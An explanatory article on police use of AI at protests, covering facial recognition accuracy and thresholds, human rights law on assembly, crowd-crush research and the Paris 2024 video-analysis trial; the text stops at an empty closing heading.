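# AI in the policing of protests and its effects on civil liberties

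## What police decide at a protest and what AI tells them

Police in many countries use artificial intelligence to prepare for protests, watch them and investigate them afterwards. Crowd-analysis software uses video to estimate how densely people are standing or where they are moving, without matching faces to identities. Forecasting software estimates how likely unrest is at a given place and time, and threat-detection software searches public posts for signs of planned violence. Facial recognition compares faces in footage or photographs with images of people the police already know. These tools normally give officers a score, an alert, a match or a forecast, and a person formally makes the decision.

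One long-running dispute about such tools is over how much that person really decides. Another is over the tools' effect on protest. People may hesitate to exercise their right to peaceful assembly if they expect the police to find out who came.

### The decisions in order

England and Wales are a convenient example because the police there publish detailed guidance on each step. Before a march, a senior officer can impose conditions such as a finishing time or a noise limit. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the officer must reasonably believe that the protest may result in serious disorder, serious damage to property or serious disruption to the life of the community, or that its organisers aim to intimidate people. A Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes two changes to these powers. Police must consider the combined disruption of repeated protests, even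 if no single protest would be disruptive enough to justify conditions. Commanders in off-site control rooms may also impose conditions on a live protest, which previously only the most senior officer at the scene could do. These commanders depend more than an officer at the scene on the information sent to the control room, including software output.

The AI output that helps police decide whether to impose conditions on a protest is a forecast, usually a probability or a risk level for a place and a date. *Power and Protest* (Matulionyte and Zalnieriute, 2024) mentions two patents, obtained by the US government in 2014 and 2016, that could help it predict from social media when a protest will break out. But only a forecast of serious disorder or disruption helps to justify conditions, and that is harder to make than a forecast that people will protest. *National protest operational advice*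 (College of Policing and National Police Chiefs’ Council, 2023), written for British commanders, warns that material from social media is not always accurate or representative of everyone involved.

Police then decide how many officers to send. According to the College of Policing's *Public order public safety* (2013), an event needs dedicated, trained public order officers when there is a reasonably foreseeable risk to order or safety and the work goes beyond day-to-day policing. Planners assess the people likely to attend (who they are, what they can do, what they intend and how soon), the objects they may bring, the place and the general situation. Software can contribute an estimate of attendance or a threat alert, which is typically a flagged post or account. The College also wants planners to treat every event as unique, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts based on past events.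 Too few officers may leave marchers exposed to attack, but a heavy police presence can worsen the crowd's mood. The 2023 advice lists the crowd's perception of police action among the things that can change its behaviour quickly.

Once people have gathered, commanders decide whether to step in, contain part of the crowd or disperse it. AI typically gives them an estimate of crowd density in people per square metre, or an alert about sudden movement. Density is good evidence of a risk of crushing but poor evidence of violence, since a cheerful crowd can be as dense as a furious one. This matters because the legal tests for containment and dispersal depend largely on violence. The UN Human Rights Committee is a body of experts that monitors the treaty containing the right of assembly. Its *General comment No. 37* (2020), which interprets that right, permits containment only against actual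 violence or an imminent threat from the people contained. Police may disperse an assembly that is no longer peaceful, or one that poses an imminent threat of serious violence which targeted arrests or similar measures could not deal with. As a rule, they may disperse a peaceful protest for being disruptive only if the disruption is "serious and sustained".

Officers on the street also decide whom to stop, and they can use two kinds of facial recognition to do so. Live facial recognition scans the faces of everyone who passes a camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. With handheld facial recognition, which British police call operator-initiated, an officer photographs one person with a phone and searches a database. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), thirteen British forces had used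 the live version by November 2025, and South Wales and Gwent were using the handheld one. A match gives only a possible identity, so to make an arrest the officer must still have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed an offence. Watchlists can also include missing or vulnerable people as well as suspects. The journalism unit of Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation, found that police had put hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on watchlists. The police could not say exactly how many or why.

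After a protest, investigators decide whom to pursue. Retrospective facial recognition compares a face from stored footage or a photograph with a database and returns one or more candidate matches. British forces run over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, for crimes of every kind. According to a Home Office factsheet, the method identified 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute describe a case in which Detroit police used facial recognition to identify a Black Lives Matter protester, whom they arrested and charged with reckless driving and resisting arrest. Unlike an officer watching someone walk away, investigators have time to look for other evidence. But the footage may show thousands of people who did nothing wrong, and police can search for any of them for as long as they keep it.

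### How face matching works

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. The system compares this template with those it has already made from every picture on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score for each pair. If a score is above the threshold, which the police can adjust, the system issues an alert showing the two pictures side by side. An operator and an officer near the camera then judge whether the pictures show the same person, a step that the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls adjudication, and the officer decides whether to approach. In Britain, the system immediately deletes the template of anyone who does not match.

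Suppose six people walk past a camera and two of them, Ana and Ben, are on the watchlist. Ana is looking straight ahead and scores 0.71 against her own picture. Ben has a cap pulled down and scores 0.58 against his. Carl is not on the list, but he resembles a man who is, and scores 0.62. The other three score below 0.50. With the threshold at 0.55, the system flags Ana, Ben and Carl, so the police find both wanted people but may also stop Carl by mistake. With the threshold at 0.65, the system flags only Ana, so the police leave Carl alone but miss Ben. No threshold gets all six right, because Carl scores higher than Ben.

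The example also shows that a "false alert rate" depends on what the number of false alerts is divided by. At the lower threshold, one passer-by in six caused a false alert, and one alert in three was false. British police divide by everyone who passes the camera, which in a large crowd gives a far smaller figure than dividing by the number of alerts. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests that false alerts should affect no more than one passer-by in 1,000 in most deployments. It also warns forces and vendors against concentrating on catching every wanted person, because false alerts may then become unmanageable.

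The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off using video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, nearly 4,000 times in all. Researchers compared the video with about 180,000 custody photographs. They added the volunteers' own pictures to this set to count correct matches, then removed them to count false alerts.

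| Threshold | Volunteers correctly matched | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 |

These thresholds apply only to Corsight's product. The software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using in 2023, made by the Japanese firm NEC, scores similarity from zero to one, according to Computer Weekly, so a threshold means little unless one knows which software it applies to. The length of the watchlist also matters, and the laboratory expects a list a tenth as long to produce about a tenth as many false alerts.

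At the lower threshold of 45, the false alert rate was about 5% for Black women and zero for white women. At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, but only three volunteers caused false alerts at that setting, too few to reveal a difference if there was one. The test conditions were also easier than those at a demonstration. The days were sunny, and the volunteers were told not to bunch together or look down at their phones. The system would probably miss more people in a packed march with masks and placards.

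Where to set the threshold is therefore a policy choice, and British police have disagreed about it. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents about retrospective searches of the Police National Database. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. That drop does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. The Home Office relies on human checks, in which a trained operator and then an investigator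 review every match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

### The right of assembly and the duty to protect it

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly, as do Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The Human Rights Committee interprets "peaceful" broadly. It does not count pushing and shoving or blocking traffic as violence, and it says police should not attribute isolated violent acts to the other people present. An alert that one man threw a bottle therefore gives police evidence about him but very little about the thousand people around him.

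Under both treaties, a restriction on the right must pass a three-part test. It must have a basis in law that is precise enough for people to know what it prohibits. It must be necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, and the only aims the Covenant accepts are national security, public safety, public order, public health, morals and the rights of others. It must also be proportionate, so that the harm to the right does not outweigh the benefit. The authorities must show that the restriction meets all three conditions. American courts use a different test. Broadly, officials may regulate the time, place and manner of a protest if the rule does not depend on the protest's message, is narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leaves protesters other good ways to communicate.

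The 2023 advice gives British commanders questions for judging proportionality, two of which apply well to software. The first is whether the measure has a rational connection to its aim. A forecast that is no better than guesswork has no such connection, so accuracy is a legal matter as well as a technical one. The second is whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. If the concern is a crush at a narrow bridge, police only need to count people, not identify them. The European Court of Human Rights applied the proportionality test to facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* in 2023 and ruled against Russia.

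The College of Policing and National Police Chiefs' Council advise that a commander's decision should be judged on the information available at the time, not on facts that emerge later. This is fair to people who must decide quickly, but it also means that a wrong alert from a decision-support system can help justify a restriction. The best safeguard is probably the requirement that the officer's belief be reasonable, which is hard to assess unless the officer knew how often the system is wrong.

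Privacy matters to assembly because crowds have traditionally hidden the individuals in them. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute argue that people join protests when they feel safe from later punishment, and that facial recognition removes this safety by identifying individuals. Protesters who wear masks to avoid identification risk arrest. The Human Rights Committee accepts much of this. It says that people keep their right to privacy in a public street, that facial recognition can infringe it, and that the authorities should let protesters remain anonymous unless their conduct gives grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason. The Committee also recognises a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity for fear of being watched or punished. Police can cause this effect without using force. In a 2022 case cited in the British advice, the High Court found that merely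 warning organisers about prosecution could discourage them from exercising their rights.

Police would fail in their duty if they stayed away from protests, because states must protect peaceful assemblies as well as leave them alone. That can mean closing roads or standing between marchers and people who want to hurt them. The authorities may not ban a march just because opponents might attack it. According to the Human Rights Committee, they would have to show, from a concrete risk assessment, that even a large deployment could not contain the violence. This duty to protect is the strongest argument for some of the software. Police can use crowd-density estimates to anticipate a crush, and an alert about an armed attacker can let a march go ahead under guard when a nervous commander might otherwise have cancelled it. The Committee acknowledges that surveillance technology can protect the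 public by detecting threats of violence.

The argument is strongest for crowd-analysis software, which can protect people without identifying them. It does not support searching footage to identify people who merely attended. Live facial recognition is contested. In a consultation on new legislation, the Home Office accepts that such technology can interfere with freedom of expression and assembly, but wants the law to weigh that interference against public safety. Liberty holds that police should never use facial recognition at protests. A force might reply that a watchlist limited to people who have attacked similar marches protects the marchers. That would be a serious answer if the list were really so limited, but the people walking past the camera have no way to check.

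## Measuring and modelling dangerous crowds

Crowd-analysis software can protect protesters from a crush only if researchers know what makes a crowd deadly and cameras can show the danger early enough for someone to act. Most of the evidence comes from pilgrimages and festivals.

In many crowd disasters the victims suffocated. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) describes how this can happen without anyone panicking or pushing on purpose. When people stand close enough together, small pushes pass from body to body and their force adds up. At about seven people per square metre, shock waves can carry people three metres or more. If someone stumbles, the people behind cannot stop and fall on top, and those at the bottom cannot breathe.

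### Density, speed and flow

Flow is the number of people who cross each metre of a line every second. It depends on walking speed and on density, in people per square metre:

flow = density × speed

If there are two people per square metre and they walk at 0.6 metres per second, the flow is 1.2 people per second for each metre of width. A gate five metres wide then lets through six people a second. But people slow down as a crowd thickens, so beyond a certain density the flow falls.

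Suppose 600 people a minute walk into an enclosed yard of 500 square metres, and the only way out is a gate five metres wide. The gate passes 80 people per metre each minute, or 400 in total, so the yard gains 200 people a minute. After ten minutes it holds 2,000 people, or four per square metre. If stewards stop the arrivals then, the yard will empty in five minutes. If they do not, the density reaches six people per square metre after 15 minutes. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen found in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* that above this density the flow fell to a third or less. If the flow through the gate falls to a third, the yard gains about 467 people a minute and the density reaches almost eight people per square metre within another two minutes.

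### Turbulence and crowd pressure

Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen studied video of a disaster at Mina, near Mecca, during the Hajj pilgrimage on 12 January 2006. Their software measured the position and speed of pilgrims in a 20 by 14 metre area with about 95% accuracy. The pilgrims walked smoothly until 11:53, when stop-and-go waves began to run through the crowd. At 12:19 the movement became irregular and the crowd started to throw people in all directions. The researchers call this crowd turbulence, and the accident began where it was most violent.

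The ground there was flat and practically open, so a narrow exit alone does not explain the accident. Nor did people ever come to a complete stop, even at ten per square metre, although the usual flow formulas assume that they would. The researchers therefore proposed a second measure of danger, which they call crowd pressure:

crowd pressure = density × variance of velocity

Crowd pressure is the crowd's density multiplied by the variance of its velocities, which is the average squared difference between people's velocities and the mean. At six people per square metre, if velocities typically differ from the mean by 0.03 metres per second, the crowd pressure is 6 × 0.0009, or about 0.005 per second squared. If they differ by 0.06, it is about 0.022. At Mina, turbulence set in at 0.02. Crowd pressure is different from the physical force on anyone's chest, and the critical value changes with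 the size of the area over which the software averages.

According to *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008), the accident started about ten minutes after the turbulence did, which is enough time to stop more people arriving if someone notices the turbulence. The paper warns that watching camera screens is a poor way to detect it, partly because local density varies so much. However, the pressure threshold is based on very little data. In video of the same place a year earlier, the pressure stayed lower and no accident happened, which fits the theory but adds only one more case.

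### The social force model

Planners can also simulate a crowd before it gathers. Many simulations descend from a model that Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed in 1995. It treats each pedestrian as a particle and calculates how their velocity changes from moment to moment:

change in velocity = drive + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attraction + random variation

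The drive is the difference between a person's desired and actual velocity, divided by a reaction time of about half a second. Desired speeds average 1.34 metres per second. Repulsion from other people and from walls grows steeply as the person gets closer to them. The attraction term draws people towards friends, street performers and shop windows. Anything outside a person's field of view counts for half as much. Even without the attraction and random terms, simulated walkers going in opposite directions sorted themselves into lanes, and two groups meeting at a narrow door took turns going through, as real pedestrians do.

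Five years later Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, added two forces between people who touch. One resists the squeezing of their bodies, and the other is friction as they slide past each other. In the model, an 80-kilogram person standing still who wants to walk at one metre per second has a forward force of 160 newtons. The repulsion from a person standing in front is 2,000 newtons at contact and fades quickly with distance. It balances the forward force at a gap of about 20 centimetres, where the simulated walker stops. Someone who wants to run at five metres per second has a forward force of 800 newtons and stops at seven centimetres. If others push from behind, the bodies touch and friction starts to act.

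The simulation's best-known result is that "faster is slower". When 200 people all wanted to move faster than 1.5 metres per second, they took longer to leave through a one-metre door because friction locked them into arches across it. *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) reports that some later experiments confirmed this and others contradicted it. In one experiment, people who pushed forward firmly but without aggression got out more efficiently than people who stayed calm and patient.

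Haghani and Ronchi's more serious objection is to the idea of panic itself. The evidence does not support the assumption that people facing death start to compete with each other, and one of the works the 2000 paper cites for its account of panic is titled *The myth of panic*. The model is also very hard to fit to real data, because nobody can see how fast a person stuck in a jam wants to go. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek said they had found no suitable data on escape panics to test the model, and the later Mina study found that existing simulations could not reproduce turbulence. The model is probably most useful for checking whether a gate or corridor is wide enough, and least useful for predicting what frightened people will do.

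### Police cordons at the Love Parade

The Love Parade, a German dance music festival, took place in Duisburg on 24 July 2010. That day, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured on a ramp that served as both the main entrance and the main exit. The organisers had expected 90,000 people to arrive and 55,000 to leave between five and six o'clock. Fences had reduced the usable width of the ramp to 10.59 metres. In a report that Helbing and Mukerji summarise, the crowd expert Keith Still multiplied this width by a safe flow of 82 people per metre per minute and got a capacity of about 52,000 an hour, little more than a third of what the plan required. Experts differ about the safe flow. Helbing and Mukerji use a maximum of 73.5 in their own calculation, which would make the capacity even lower. The organisers had commissioned a crowd study, but it concentrated on emergency evacuation and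 did not analyse normal arrivals and departures in detail.

This calculation shows that the plan was bad, but it does not explain the deaths. Far fewer people came and went than the organisers had expected, and the crush did not happen at the narrowest part of the ramp. Helbing and Mukerji reconstructed the afternoon from videos and official documents and concluded that many problems, including the way the police tried to help, had made each other worse.

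By mid-afternoon arriving visitors had formed a jam at the top of the ramp. To give it time to clear, police formed lines across the tunnels leading to the ramp at 15:50 and 15:57, and soon afterwards a third line across the ramp. They expected to need about ten minutes, but the jam did not clear. The crowds behind the tunnel lines grew, and by about 16:21 both of those lines had given way. The third held until 16:24, with people trying to leave on one side and others trying to get in on the other. Turbulence is visible in videos from about 16:34, and the first reports of deaths came at 17:02.

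Helbing and Mukerji point out that police often use cordons to control violent crowds. At Duisburg the cordons closed off the way out as well as the way in. People then began climbing a pole, a container and a narrow staircase to escape. Officers could have mistaken this for an attempt to storm the festival. The same mistake seems at least as likely at a protest, where officers may already expect disorder.

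### Circling crowds in Pamplona

Researchers cannot ethically create a dangerous crowd, and *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that data from real ones are hard to collect. In *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) studied one that forms predictably. At noon every 6 July, more than 5,000 people fill a Pamplona square about 50 metres long and 20 wide for the opening of the San Fermín festival. The team filmed them from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They used a neural network to locate people's heads in the images, and a method from fluid mechanics to measure the crowd's movement by comparing successive images.

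The average density rose steadily to almost six people per square metre, and in places it reached nine. When the average reached about four people per square metre, half an hour before the opening, the movement changed abruptly. Groups of hundreds of people began to move together in rough circles, some clockwise and others anticlockwise, although nobody was leading them. Each turn took about 18 seconds. Such a group can weigh more than ten tonnes, so it can crush anyone between it and a wall. The time per turn depended on the width of the space. When security staff divided the crowd in two after the opening, each half circled faster.

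Gu and colleagues found similar oscillations in video from the Love Parade in Duisburg and concluded that the movement there was periodic, not chaotic as earlier researchers had believed. This evidence is thin, because it consists of two clips lasting about two minutes in total, and the team could estimate the density in only one of them, from a single image.

The team proposes an early warning based on this rhythm. Software would monitor the video and raise an alarm when it detected a regular oscillation, which appears while people are still moving less than a body's width. It would not need to recognise or follow anyone. But the oscillations appeared in all four years at a festival that the researchers describe as safe, so the alarm would have sounded each year without a disaster. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to stop letting people in, but it would not reliably predict deaths.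 The cause of the circling is unsettled. Gu and colleagues explain it by friction with the ground and confinement by walls, whereas *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) reproduces it, with a period of about 12 seconds, by simulating how people's legs and bodies move as they lose and regain their balance.

### What Seoul installed after Itaewon

To measure density, software has to find the people in an image and work out how much ground they cover. People far from the camera look smaller and block one another from view. The Pamplona team matched points in its video to a satellite picture and corrected for the height of people's heads. It used a neural network already trained on 300 pictures of dense crowds and trained it further on four images from its own footage. The network's total came within 5% of a manual count. Counts from a street camera without such preparation may be less accurate.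 An accurate total can also hide errors in small areas, which matter because the densest spots at Mina were about twice as crowded as the average.

Seoul began installing such systems after a crush in the nightlife district of Itaewon killed almost 160 people at Halloween 2022. According to The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023), the city planned to start counting people automatically on 27 October 2023 and to alert disaster safety teams in district offices. The South China Morning Post reported that the network would have 909 cameras in 71 places by the end of that year. Officials would watch 16 areas especially closely and could disperse people once there were three per square metre.

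Other thresholds vary by location. Smart City Korea (2022), an official site, describes early plans in Mapo district. The Asia Business Daily reports on electronic signs around Gangnam Station, and its *Real-time Monitoring of High-Density Crowds in Busy Districts like Yongsan-gu Itaewon* covers the district where the crush happened.

| Place | People per square metre | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mapo | 2–3 | Staff watch the cameras more closely |
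| Mapo | 4–5 | An emergency team mobilises and staff inform the police and fire service |
| Gangnam Station | 5 or more | Signs turn red and loudspeakers ask people to disperse |
| Yongsan | About 6 | Loudspeakers and billboards warn the public |

The Yongsan warning comes late if judged by Pamplona, where the crowd began to circle at four people per square metre. The district has since planned earlier steps. For Halloween 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon*, the district combined 141 cameras with more than 1,300 personnel. As congestion increased, staff would reduce the danger without sending anyone home, first by encouraging people to keep to the right and then by separating those entering Itaewon Station from those leaving it.

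It is harder to establish whether the software has prevented a crush. The Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* credits AI crowd management with preventing accidents in another nightlife area in 2023, when about twice the usual number of people came. But 1,710 staff were also on duty, and nobody knows what would have happened without the cameras. Seoul also plans to use AI cameras for more than managing crowds. Smart City Korea's *AI based Selective Monitoring System* (2023) describes a plan to convert about 160,000 cameras to AI by 2026, including some in parks and on hiking trails. Operators would then see only the video that appears to show an incident. A city that has installed such cameras to prevent accidents could later use them to watch demonstrations.

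### Counting marchers in Hong Kong

Automated counting had a large trial on 1 July 2019, when people marched through Hong Kong on the anniversary of its return to China, many of them angry about a bill to allow extraditions to the mainland. Reuters' *Mass movement* (2019) gave the organisers' estimate as 550,000 and the police's as 190,000. The estimates differed partly because the police reported the number present at the peak, while the organisers included everyone who took part.

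Chow, Yip and Wong (2023), in *An integrated framework of mobile crowd estimation*, describe an independent count. They set up seven iPads on bridges at two points along the route. The software drew a box around each person, followed it from one frame to the next and added one to the count when it crossed a virtual line. Volunteers also counted by hand for one minute in every five. To avoid counting marchers twice, the team asked 500 people at the second point whether they had passed the first, and 68.2% had. The total was therefore everyone at the first point plus the other 31.8% of those at the second:

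200,762 + 0.318 × 239,648 ≈ 276,970

The researchers' 95% confidence interval of 263,663 to 290,276 is too narrow. At the first counting point, the software's and volunteers' counts agreed to within about 2%. At the second, the software had counted 223,395 people by 19:19, when darkness made it unreliable, while the volunteers had counted only 135,525 when they stopped at around 19:30. The team extended both counts to the end of the march by fitting curves and then averaged them. The software's figures alone give a total of 290,571 and the manual figures alone give 263,368, both just outside the interval. The two methods were also not fully independent, because every half hour the team compared seven settings of the software with a manual count of a short video and kept the setting that came closest. Even so, both methods gave a turnout of about half what the organisers claimed.

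The AI estimate also changed after the event. The South China Morning Post's *How AI helps count accurate crowd numbers in Hong Kong protests* gave it as 265,000, about 12,000 below the number the researchers later published.

To protect the marchers' privacy, the team pointed the cameras at people's backs and kept only a one-minute video every half hour for checking. Police who want to count marchers could take the same precautions.

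### Police lines and tear gas

The march also showed how easily a protest can disrupt crowd measurement. Some marchers broke through a police barricade and took a parallel street that bypassed the first counting point. The researchers had seen similar detours in June and had a spare team ready, which counted 22,772 people there. They did not add this count to the total because most of these people rejoined the main route and passed the second counting point. Any who went home before reaching it are missing from the final figure. Umbrellas and placards hid people from the cameras, and tear gas or smoke would presumably hide more.

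Findings about very dense crowds probably carry over best to protests, because bodies press on each other in the same way whatever brought people together. If police contain 2,500 people in 1,000 square metres and then tighten the line until 500 square metres are left, the density doubles from 2.5 to 5 people per square metre. That is above the level at which the Pamplona crowd began to circle, and the people inside, who have done nothing to cause the danger, cannot leave.

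Models of how people choose to move are less well supported. In the social force model, walls are fixed, but a real line of officers can advance, open or give way. Tear gas simultaneously changes where everyone nearby wants to go and how fast, which are the quantities researchers find hardest to measure. Chow and colleagues mention simulations of riots and of conflicts between police and protesters, but say that few large simulations have used observations of a real event.

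Crowd pressure could also cause false alarms. Suppose people run from a police charge at a density of one per square metre, with local velocities that typically differ from the mean by half a metre per second. The formula gives 0.25, more than ten times the threshold from Mina, though everyone has plenty of room. Software would also have to check the density before raising an alarm.

None of the studies of Mina, Duisburg, Pamplona or Hong Kong describes a police force using a crowd model to make a decision during a protest. Researchers analysed the first three crowds from video afterwards, and academics ran the Hong Kong count. Seoul's systems come closer because some of their alerts reach the police, but the city introduced them for nightlife and holiday crowds. France tried density alerts around the Paris 2024 Olympics. At a protest, perhaps the most valuable use of these tools would be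 to measure the density inside a police cordon so that officers can open it before the crowd becomes dangerous. Officers would also need a clear exit and a way to tell people about it. The police at Duisburg had no working loudspeakers on the ramp.

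## Crowd-analysis software at the Paris 2024 Olympics

Police and transport companies in France used crowd-analysis software on live crowds before, during and after the Paris 2024 Olympics. From April to December 2024, they ran it at about 30 events, in some 70 places and on up to about 800 cameras. A committee of members of parliament, independent experts and representatives of the software's users assessed the trial in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025). None of the events was a political demonstration, but police could use several of the software's alerts, such as those for overcrowding or sudden movement, at a march.

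### What the law allowed

Article 10 of the Olympics law, *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), let the police, the fire services and the security staff of SNCF (the national railway) and RATP (the Paris metro operator) use software to analyse live video from security cameras. A decree listed eight events the software could flag: an abandoned object, a weapon, a fire, a person on the ground after a fall, a person or vehicle in a restricted area, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, a sudden crowd movement and excessive crowd density.

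The law banned facial recognition and all other biometric identification (recognising someone from features of their body). Users could not link the software to other files of personal data, and an alert alone could not justify a prosecution or any other decision about an individual. The analysis also had to be live, so investigators could not use it to search old footage for a suspect.

The law allowed the software only for sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Its word for "event", *manifestation*, can also mean a political demonstration, but a protest march fits none of the three categories. However, the law also covered the area around an event and the transport leading to it, so a protest outside a stadium could have passed a camera running the software.

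The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to check that each use was proportionate before authorising it for up to a month. The law allowed the prefect to withdraw an authorisation if the reasons for it no longer applied. The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French legislation, upheld the article in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) on condition that the prefect be required to withdraw the authorisation immediately in such cases.

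Authorisation was a limited check in Paris because the prefect of police, who gave it, also heads the force that was using the software. The prefect signed the order for the start of the Olympics on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, but the prefecture published it five days later, when it was too late to ask a court to stop the software from being switched on.

### From video to alert

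Wintics, a private company, supplied the software for the Paris police, SNCF and RATP. A competitor, Videtics, supplied Cannes, the only town that took part. The companies trained their software beforehand on many short video clips, labelling, for example, those that showed someone falling. The software did not keep learning after delivery, so it could not correct its own mistakes.

Staff then set up each camera separately. They drew a zone on its image, such as the tracks beside a platform, and chose which events the software should look for there. They also set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre or how long a bag could be left unattended.

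Suppose a woman puts down her suitcase and walks to a ticket machine just outside the camera's view. After a minute the software sends an alert that gives the camera, the time and the words "abandoned object", but does not mark the suitcase on the screen. The operator has to work out what caused the alert and check nearby cameras, where the woman comes into view. The alert fits the software's settings, since nobody was standing by the suitcase, but it is of no use.

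At RATP, operators in a separate room passed anything that looked serious to the security control centre, which decided whether to send a team. RATP would have liked the software to highlight the cause of each alert, but SNCF preferred its operators to examine the picture without that influence. The Comité d'évaluation cites a warning from the national human rights commission, CNCDH (2024), that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations and may end up carrying them out without checking them. Leaving out the highlight may reduce this risk, but makes each check slower.

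### What the alerts were worth

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. They did keep statistics during the Paralympics. In the table, a false alert is an alert for an event that had not happened.

| User and period | Event flagged | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Excessive density | 401 | 42 |
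| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong-way movement | 21 | 0 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Sudden crowd movement | 2 | 0 |
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a restricted area | 1,546 | 324 |
| RATP, Olympics | Excessive density | 346 | 41 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 |

Most of the correct alerts were not useful either. RATP considered only 14 of its 2,085 alerts relevant to its operations. Eleven of these were for people in restricted areas, two for abandoned objects and one for crowd density. The Paris police counted 55 of their 431 alerts as useful because the control room acted on them. Yet the Comité d'évaluation credits the software with only one intervention by the Paris police in the whole trial, against an intruder at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF made seven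 interventions, three during the Olympics. The trial had cost about €886,000 by January 2025.

The software worked best at detecting when someone had crossed a line. At one Olympic site, a single step in the wrong direction was enough to trigger an alert. Restricted areas were harder to monitor because a camera flattens the scene, so the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the tracks. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software also flagged insects and moving branches as intruders. It was still valuable there because it monitored a large area on the far bank of the river where no patrol was permanently stationed.

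Density alerts matter more for protests, and their low rate of false alerts is somewhat misleading. To limit the number of alerts, users often set the threshold above five people per square metre, which is higher than the density at which the Pamplona crowd began to circle. The software sometimes counted tightly packed people poorly, especially from the police cameras, which were mounted high. When crowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure density was in a position to detect it. No density alert in the trial led anyone to send a team.

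The trial gives almost no evidence of how well the software detects sudden crowd movements. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics, and SNCF had two in all. The software could mistake a group of people calmly walking in the same direction for a surge. RATP considered staging a crowd movement with its staff in a closed station but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law allowed this.

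Detecting abandoned objects caused the most trouble for the transport companies. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from things like puddles and reflections. Of its 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, leaving 21 worth checking. The software sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for objects. Anyone who used such alerts to decide whom to move on would therefore be targeting homeless people, even if unintentionally.

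The software hardly worked for detecting fallen people or fires. The police stopped using it to detect falls because it confused a fallen person with any object of about the same size, and in Cannes it mistook the pavement for a person. Headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset set off fire alerts.

At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, the software produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute around the clock, for one police officer per shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The town later chose its cameras more carefully and raised the thresholds, after which staff were much happier with the system. At the Christmas market, officers went to the scene after a weapon alert and found a blunt sword that someone had won at the funfair.

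Several causes of failure had little to do with the software. Staff had set up the cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to turn some off. The Games also brought so many police, soldiers and volunteers to Paris that someone was usually already there before an alert could help. The software may therefore be more useful on an ordinary day. But users rarely checked how many events it had missed, so nobody knows how much they could have relied on it with fewer people on duty.

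### Detecting fights in Germany

The French rules did not allow software to look for aggressive behaviour, although RATP staff said they would like it to detect brawls. German police have gone further by testing software that looks for patterns of movement supposedly typical of a crime in preparation. The software, from a Fraunhofer research institute, does not recognise faces. Mannheim started a pilot in late 2018, and Hamburg began a three-month trial in July 2023 on Hansaplatz, a square in the St. Georg district.

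Detecting a fight is harder than noticing someone on a railway track, because a person with an outstretched arm may be throwing a punch, waving to a friend or holding up a placard. The weapon-detection software in Cannes raised false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. Protesters wave, run, jump and link arms, so software designed for an ordinary city square would probably raise many false alarms at a march. If those alarms led commanders to believe that fighting had broken out, police could escalate to riot gear, dispersal or other more forceful tactics.

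### Should the trial continue?

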